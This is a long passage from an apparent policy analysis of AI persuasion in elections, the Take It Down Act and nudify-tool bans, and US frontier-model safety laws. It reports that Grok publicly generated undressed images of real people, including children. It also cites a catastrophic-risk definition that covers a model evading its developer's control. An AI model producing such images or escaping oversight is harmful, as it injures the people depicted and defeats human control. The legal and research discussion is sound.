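| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring mattered least, although it is often what worries people about AI propaganda. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the first row of the table. The British experiments are the better evidence on this point because they were very large and showed the advantage with two models. The size of the advantage may still depend on how the conversation works.

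Chatbots were most persuasive when they gave many facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A chatbot that has to produce dozens of factual claims is more likely to include some false ones.

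California's AB 2839 would not have applied to any of these conversations because it covered only audio and visual media. Rules for frontier models would not cover some of the persuasion either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model trained with less than 1% of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, was about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o when it used the reply-picking method. The reply-picker was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system would not run on a laptop, but GPT-4o's estimated training compute is also below the threshold.

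In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. They ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In the US presidential experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved Trump supporters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them had settled views of the candidates. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

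Even the American effect is larger than the effects researchers usually find for video advertisements. But such comparisons can favour the chatbot by giving it more time. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the human advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could talk to a participant for up to 500 seconds.

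### From a paid experiment to an election

A four-point shift on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 4% of people change their votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

Attention is a bigger problem. Participants in a paid study have already agreed to discuss politics. Hackenburg's participants talked for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, which suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they start. But a campaign first has to get voters to start one, and the voters most willing to talk to a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate.

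Suppose a state has 5 million voters, a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of them, and 1% of those people switch to the campaign's candidate (all invented figures). The chatbot would talk to 100,000 people and gain 1,000 votes. Each switch would also take a vote from the opponent, so the margin would change by 2,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. That would matter only in an extremely close race, and the opponent could run a chatbot too.

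Evidence from older campaign methods supports some caution. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of canvassing, mail and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Effects measured immediately after contact had often faded by election day. A chatbot that answers a voter's own objections might persuade more voters than a leaflet does, and researchers may soon be able to test this. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) reports that campaigns are increasingly using chatbots to talk to voters, who risk hearing promises that the candidate doesn't endorse.

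### Whether politicians gain by crying fake

Researchers have tested the liar's dividend more directly than any other part of the trust problem. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants saw a true report of a politician's misconduct, and some then read a statement from the politician falsely dismissing it as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while another blamed the politician's opponents and encouraged supporters to rally.

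Both versions raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Neither reduced participants' general trust in the media. On this evidence, a politician can benefit from the existence of fakes without any measurable loss of trust in news. A law could therefore fail to protect trust and still be needed for accountability, or the reverse.

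The result for video is reassuring but may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap and common. Viewers had rarely seen a good fake then, so they had little reason to believe a politician who called a recording false. They have more reason to after an autumn of watching AI-made campaign advertisements. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments under 2026 conditions.

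A field experiment in Germany comes closer to measuring the diffuse effect. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones. These readers became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations, and trusted news less, by 0.1 standard deviations. They also trusted the newspaper itself less. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more often in the days that followed, and after five months slightly more of them still subscribed. They seem to have placed more value on a source with a reputation to protect because fakes are hard to spot. Readers of a respected newspaper already had such a source, though, and people who get their news from strangers' posts may react differently.

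A fall in trust is not always harmful, because viewers should doubt more videos if more of them are fake. It is harmful when people reject genuine recordings without getting better at rejecting false ones. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found this pattern in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), where general warnings made participants disbelieve real political videos and did not help them identify fake ones. Public education about deepfakes, which Judge Mendez suggested as an alternative to California's ban, carries the same risk.

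### The case that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical argument in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), before the first big election year with widely available generative AI. They argued that even if AI made misinformation more plentiful, most people would still see little of it, because they don't look for it and a larger supply doesn't create demand. Greater realism would add little because crude fakes and misleading captions already satisfied the people who wanted them. Personalisation would also add little because tailored messages had shown little extra power to persuade.

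The 2024 elections mostly fitted this argument. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* found cartoonish images, such as Donald Trump riding a cat, rather than the convincing deepfakes experts had feared. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire took 20 minutes and $1 to make, but PolitiFact notes that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact also notes that AI did not drive the false story about immigrants eating pets. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the other half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

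The claim about personalisation has held up well since then, as tailoring added less than half a point in the largest experiments. The claim about demand is weaker than it was in 2023, because a campaign that buys television time can show its fakes to viewers who weren't looking for them. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cheap substitutes still applies to much of what campaigns made in 2026. An actor or an editor could have produced a version of the Talarico advertisement, though perhaps not as many similar ones as quickly.

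The evidence of AI's persuasive power is now strongest for conversation, which none of the three fears was about. A chatbot that answers one voter's objections at length is more like a canvasser than a deepfake, and a campaign can run thousands of copies at once. The sceptics were largely right about fake images and posts in 2024, but we can't infer from their argument what persuasive chatbots will do once many voters use them.

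### What nobody has measured

By early December, no study had credibly estimated how many votes AI changed in the 2026 midterms or in any earlier election. Researchers can't isolate the effect of AI-made advertisements by comparing races with and without them, because campaigns spend most on close races and the same campaigns also buy other advertising. Because the ballot is secret, public records show who voted but not how, so researchers have to rely on surveys or on vote totals for whole areas.

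A randomised experiment would avoid the first of these problems but would have to be enormous. Suppose that voters are evenly split and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in the share who vote for a candidate. The number of people they need in each group is about

*n* ≈ 4/*d*²

A study needs about 40,000 people in each group to detect a change of one percentage point, and about 4 million in each to detect a change of a tenth of a point, which could still decide a close race. A study that finds no effect in a few thousand voters therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to change who wins.

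AI's effect on general trust is even harder to measure because, as in Rose's smoking example, almost everyone is exposed. Trends over time can't isolate it either. Gallup's polls put Americans' trust in the mass media at 32% in 2016, before political deepfakes existed, and at 28% in 2025. Politicians' attacks on the press, social media and the decline of local newspapers could each explain a drop of that size. The experiments show only that reminders of AI fakes can lower trust a little, at least for a while. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* makes a broader claim, which may well be true, that misuse of AI is eroding public trust in elections.

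A study could track one part of the ambient effect by showing the same mix of genuine and fake recordings to a new random sample of voters each year and measuring how well they tell the two apart. If belief in the genuine recordings fell while belief in the fakes stayed the same, that would be good evidence of harm, but not of what caused it.

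## Laws on nonconsensual intimate images

The spread of nonconsensual intimate images is easier to measure than a loss of trust in recordings, because researchers can ask people whether their images have been shared. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that 1 in 8 American adults had intimate content shared without their consent or were threatened with this. About 90% of victims are women.

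That research covers real images as well as fakes. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about fakes alone. About 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to being perpetrators. The first figure is probably too low for 2026, since people can't report a fake they have never seen and the tools have become easier to use. People in countries with specific laws against such images also reported being victims, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws don't deter enough. But one survey can't show how many victims those countries would have had without the laws.

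The main US law on nonconsensual intimate images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing these images a crime and requires platforms to remove them.

### The crime of publishing

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime, from the day it was signed, to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. The crime covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are software-made or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

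If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. They also have to prove that what the image shows is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors don't have to prove harm or lack of consent, but they do have to prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

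| Offence | Maximum prison term, adult shown | Maximum prison term, child shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a fake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

As *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, the Act does not punish people for creating or possessing these images. Someone who generates hundreds of fake nudes of a colleague and shows them to no one has not violated the Act. Images that count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) fall under older and harsher laws.

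Prosecutors began using the Act within its first year. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, mentions the arrests of two people in New York. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains that carried fake sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first sentence under the Act came in September, when James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. Because that sentence covers several crimes, it is a poor guide to what someone would receive for posting a single fake.

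### One request, from notice to removal

The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Suppose a student named Maya hears from a friend that a fake nude of her is on a large social media platform.

Maya first has to find the image and the right form to report it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found a way to report fake nudes on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to reach. Bluesky seemed to accept reports only from account holders, and ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

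Maya's request has to include a signature, enough information to locate the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith it is not consensual, and contact details. She doesn't have to prove that the image is a fake. If she leaves out a required item, the request is not valid and the deadline doesn't apply.

After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Platforms usually look for copies by *hashing*, which turns each file into a short code they can compare with other files' codes. A cropped copy is no longer identical, so the platform has no duty to look for it. Orrick recommends "perceptual" hashing, which can detect altered copies, but Li and colleagues warn that edits can defeat this too.

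A platform can meet the Act's 48-hour deadline and still leave an image up while it draws the most attention. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours.

If the image is also on a second website, Maya has to send a second request. The Act expressly covers sites that make a business of publishing such images, but an anonymous operator abroad may ignore her. Indicator notes that many fakes also circulate in private groups as disappearing messages. Victims can't see these, so they can't report them.

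A platform could also dispute whether the removal duty applies to fakes. The criminal part of the Act mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis for members of Congress, explains that a court could infer from this that Congress left fakes out of the removal duty. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which makes it more likely that the duty covers fakes too.

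If the platform does nothing, Maya can complain to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but the Act does not let Maya sue the platform herself.

The FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies of the duty in writing before the deadline and opened a complaints website on the day the duty took effect. The next day, according to Orrick, the FTC warned a dozen companies that they appeared not to be complying, but it did not name them or make a formal finding. It does not seem to have announced a case against any platform by early December. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with little consequence for platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X.

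### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested how X handled such requests before the Act, when no law required it to remove the images. They used AI to generate nude images of five women who don't exist, and ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the faces didn't match anyone real. They posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires platforms to act promptly on copyright notices.

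X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In the other group, X removed none of the images in three weeks and took no action against the accounts.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the two forms differed in more than their legal force. The copyright form asked for a street address and a link to the original picture, while the nudity form asked for an official ID. All the images showed young white women, and the posts averaged only eight views. Legal pressure is still the most likely explanation. The lead author, Qiwei Li, quoted in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), says that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

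Victims of deepfakes can rarely use copyright law themselves, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. When someone files a copyright complaint, X also passes their name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the abuser. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *A Law of One's Own* that a law designed for copyright holders works badly for intimate images.

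The Take It Down Act gives reports of intimate images legal force, which only copyright notices had in the audit. If each ignored request counts as one violation, X would now face about $1.3 million in penalties for ignoring 25 valid requests. The act also requires platforms to look for copies, which could help. In a preliminary test, X left up duplicates of images that Li and colleagues had reported, even when the same account had posted both copies. But victims still have to search for the images, file the reports and start again when an image appears on another site, as Li told Hindi.

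### Why a named victim helps in court

The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld their states' laws against publishing intimate images without consent, rejecting free-speech challenges. Most of these courts applied strict scrutiny, the test that California's election deepfake law failed.

Laws on nonconsensual intimate images protect an identifiable person who can describe the injury, so a court doesn't have to guess whether a fake is likely to change votes. Under the Take It Down Act, only the person shown or an authorised representative can request removal, whereas in California any recipient of an election fake could sue. Legislators can also define nudity without considering anyone's politics. The exception for matters of public concern gives journalists some protection, and satirists seldom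 need a nude that viewers would mistake for a real one.

The precedents give less support to laws on fakes than to laws on real images. A fake reveals nothing true about the person, so its harm is closer to defamation or humiliation than to the loss of privacy a real intimate picture causes. The *Alvarez* ruling on lies could also protect some fakes. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that purely synthetic sexual images of children are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. The Act's best defence is therefore probably its requirement that a fake show an identifiable person.

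The Act's removal duty is more vulnerable to legal challenge than its criminal provision. The Congressional Research Service considers the duty the main difference between the Act and the state laws that courts have upheld. Unlike the criminal provision, the duty could also conflict with Section 230, because the Act never says that the duty overrides that law. A platform facing a penalty could argue that Section 230 still protects it, and the FTC would have to reply that Congress had implicitly repealed that protection for these cases.

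### False notices, over-removal and encryption

Critics of the Act mostly object to the removal duty, which Pfefferkorn says creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a $53,088 penalty, but the Act protects it from claims over lawful pictures it removes in good faith. If a platform thinks a request has a 1-in-100 chance of being valid, leaving the picture up carries an expected penalty of about $530, while deleting it without checking costs almost nothing.

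Unlike the DMCA, the Take It Down Act has no process for people to contest a removal and have their material restored, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. It also lacks the DMCA's liability for knowingly false notices. Pfefferkorn fears false notices against transgender people, sex workers who publish images of themselves, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

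Defenders of the Act reply that the duty applies only to intimate images, so a platform that deletes an ordinary political video has gone beyond what the law requires. They add that the shield covers only good-faith removals based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent. They also argue that wrongly leaving an image up is worse than wrongly removing one, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but nobody can recall a fake nude after thousands of strangers have saved it.

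That last reply also shows how Congress could improve the Act, by letting people contest the removal of pictures they posted. Platforms could still take a picture down within 48 hours, then restore it if the poster showed that the person in it had consented. For now, outsiders can't tell how often platforms remove lawful images, because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how they respond.

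The Act exempts email and internet access providers but not private messaging, and Orrick expects enforcers to treat messaging platforms as covered. An end-to-end encrypted service can't see what its users send, so it can't check a report or search for copies. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that these services will weaken their encryption to comply.

One reply is that the duty applies only to images "published" on a platform. The Congressional Research Service explains that sending a picture to one person may not count as publishing it in the ordinary sense of the word. But at least one federal court, interpreting a different provision, treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing. The narrower reading would protect encryption but leave victims without a remedy against the private messages that Indicator describes.

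### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok complied in public, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the technology blog Techdirt, and some of the people in the photographs were children. Musk first joined in by having Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini, but later warned that users who misused the tool would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and a number of people have sued xAI.

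*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok was generating more than 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, it would have generated over 320,000 images in the 48 hours a platform has to act on one request.

X could probably have handled the requests. If 1 in 10 images had led to a request and each request had taken a moderator five minutes (both figures are invented), X would have needed about 170 full-time moderators, which a large company can afford. The greater difficulty is that each person shown would have had to learn that an image existed, find it and sign a request, while the user who made it only had to type a sentence.

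The removal duty was not yet in force, and it would not have covered many of these images anyway. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a fake picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither. The Act also treats a platform as a host for other people's posts, but here Musk's companies ran both the platform and the tool that made the images.

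### From the image to the tool

A takedown comes only after someone has made and posted an image, so some legislators have started to regulate earlier steps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* counts 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate images, and the vast majority target the individuals who create, request or share them. In 2025, for example, Texas made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake without consent.

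The DEFIANCE Act would also target individuals. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes go to federal court to sue the people who make or share them, with fixed damages of at least $150,000. Victims of real images have had a federal right to sue since 2022, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that right covers fakes. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, reported in late November that House leaders had not scheduled a vote. An earlier version lapsed in January 2025, and this one will too if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if it passes, many victims will collect little, because a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate usually can't pay the damages.

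*Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 report that AI-generated intimate images have affected about 600 students at nearly 90 schools around the world. Tools for making such images are plentiful. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers. Someone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computer, where no platform can filter what it makes. To prevent such use, a law has to apply to the websites that host the models or the companies that released the software they are built on.

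The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 shows how hard it is to decide which AI tools a law should cover. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. That standard fits a dedicated "nudify" app but not Grok, which has many other uses.

Minnesota's law is much broader. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and that victims can sue for damages. Only one legislator voted against the bill.

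xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department supported the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, notes that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On October 2, the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither court has explained whether the ban is constitutional.

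Masnick thinks people should shun both nudify apps and Grok, but he still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The most obvious difficulty is consent. MPR News describes a ban that depends on what a picture shows, so it could apply to an adult who edits a photo of themselves as well as to someone who digitally undresses a classmate. Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law on *sharing* intimate images, but laws of that kind center on consent and a particular victim.

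A company can't solve this with a better filter. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) explains that filters work better against CSAM because sexually explicit images of children are illegal regardless of consent, and companies can compare files with databases of known examples. An image of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person consented, which the image doesn't show. The developer of a general-purpose image tool therefore has to refuse all realistic nudity of real people or accept some abuse.

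Many people would think it reasonable to refuse all such images, since few users have a pressing need for them. A narrower ban, limited to tools designed or marketed for undressing people without consent, would be easier to defend under strict scrutiny, but it wouldn't have covered Grok. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against these images, and it has started suing users it alleges evaded them. A state could also require reasonable safeguards and punish companies that lack them, without making companies liable for every image that gets through.

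The European Union has taken a similar approach. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that are intended for making nonconsensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Companies would have to comply by December 2, 2026. In Britain, it is already a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to make one. The government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools, and planned to do so through its Crime and Policing Bill.

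### Effects on people nobody has targeted

Deepfake nudes can also have a diffuse effect if other women and girls change their behaviour to avoid becoming targets. In April 2025, England's Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, reported that girls had stopped posting pictures of themselves because they feared someone would run the pictures through a nudify app. Most of these girls had presumably never been victims, but they gave up something that boys their age could do with much less risk.

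Among adults, the best evidence concerns women whom abusers have already targeted. Li and colleagues cite studies in which victims withdrew from social life, lost relationships and had their careers damaged. YAC News describes survivors who lost work and spent months trying to get images removed. It also counts 83 congresswomen among the targets, but that would be more than half the women in Congress, so the figure needs confirmation from a less partisan source. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that any of these women has withdrawn from politics.

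*The Chilling* (2021), a study for UNESCO of online violence against women journalists, found that 30% of those surveyed censored themselves on social media in response. Few of the attacks it covers involved sexual fakes, and most of the women had experienced abuse themselves. The study shows that abuse can silence women in public roles, but it can't show how much deepfakes add to this.

A girl who deletes her photos as a precaution has no claim under the Take It Down Act, because there is no image to report. The Act could help her only by deterring people from making fakes, and tool bans could help by making fakes harder to create. To test whether either works, researchers could ask girls each year whether they avoid posting pictures, and compare the answers in places with and without a ban. It would be harder to measure how many women avoid politics for fear of being targeted with fakes,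 because women who decide not to run don't appear on candidate lists. Researchers would have to find women who had seriously considered running and ask why they decided against it.

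## US frontier model laws and their threshold for catastrophe

The Take It Down Act addresses harm to people whose intimate pictures have been posted online, while laws on frontier models address disasters that have not happened. Three states have passed frontier model laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that they define that risk in virtually identical terms, so the wording of one definition largely determines which AI harms these laws address.

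### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, was much stricter. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

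Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's size and cost are poor signs of how dangerous it is. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any replacement should rest on evidence about how AI capabilities are developing.

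In the same letter, Newsom praised bills on what he considered current risks, including misinformation, deepfakes, online privacy and disruption to jobs. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, including the election deepfake laws AB 2839 and AB 2655, which Judge Mendez has since ruled against. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told KQED that people are already trying to do the things his bill was meant to prevent, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. The two men were partly talking about different facts, since people are already attempting mass harm but nobody has yet succeeded because of AI.

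Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They also urged legislators to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. A California State Senate press release quotes their finding that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks had grown since their March draft.

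Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. By September 2025, amendments had scaled the bill back further by removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's law took a similar path. The legislature first passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then replaced it with one modelled on California's. Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition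 to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because both use the same computing-power threshold. The larger change was in the requirements for companies that exceed it.

### Which developers the laws cover

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, about 116 days to reach that total. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and nearly all of the penalties, apply only to large frontier developers.

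This trigger is easy to apply because a company can work out before training whether the law will cover its model, and a court doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. But a trigger based on training size can miss dangerous systems. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some predicted to be deadlier than any known agent. None of the three laws would cover a specialised system like this, because it is not a general-purpose model.

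Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to the revenue threshold for a similar reason. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Their members had an interest in having the rules cover more developers, but Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the thresholds every year, but only the legislature can change them.

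The revenue threshold also leaves a gap in enforcement. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must report a disaster involving that model, but none of the three laws provides a civil penalty if it fails to report, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a sufficiently large harm. The harm has to reach one of two minimums: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

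- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same elements.

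These laws don't count a risk if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. That information must be available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, including lawful military uses, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property, even if it amounts to billions of dollars.

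A developer's duties begin when its model passes the computing threshold, whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous. The definition of catastrophic risk then determines which dangers the developer has to assess and whether it has to report one that occurs.

According to the committee, the legislature chose the listed conduct because each item once required expert knowledge. This reason fits weapons and cyberattacks better than theft, since telephone fraud has never required much training. A better reason for including theft is that a model could commit it without human help, and therefore on a larger scale than any gang would have enough people to carry out.

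An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader in some ways. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the definition as it stood for a July hearing.

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that can be added together | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
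| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

The committee's September analysis mentions that amendments narrowed various definitions, but it doesn't explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" was deleted. The final law doesn't define "single incident". The deleted words could have determined whether the law covered harms that build up from many small events.

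### Five invented cases

The following cases test the limits of the definition. In each, the developer could have foreseen the harm, and the model is a frontier model unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen release kills 60 people, with a model's expert help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counts |
| 60 people die in separate suicides after chatbot conversations | Only if added together | No | No | Does not count |
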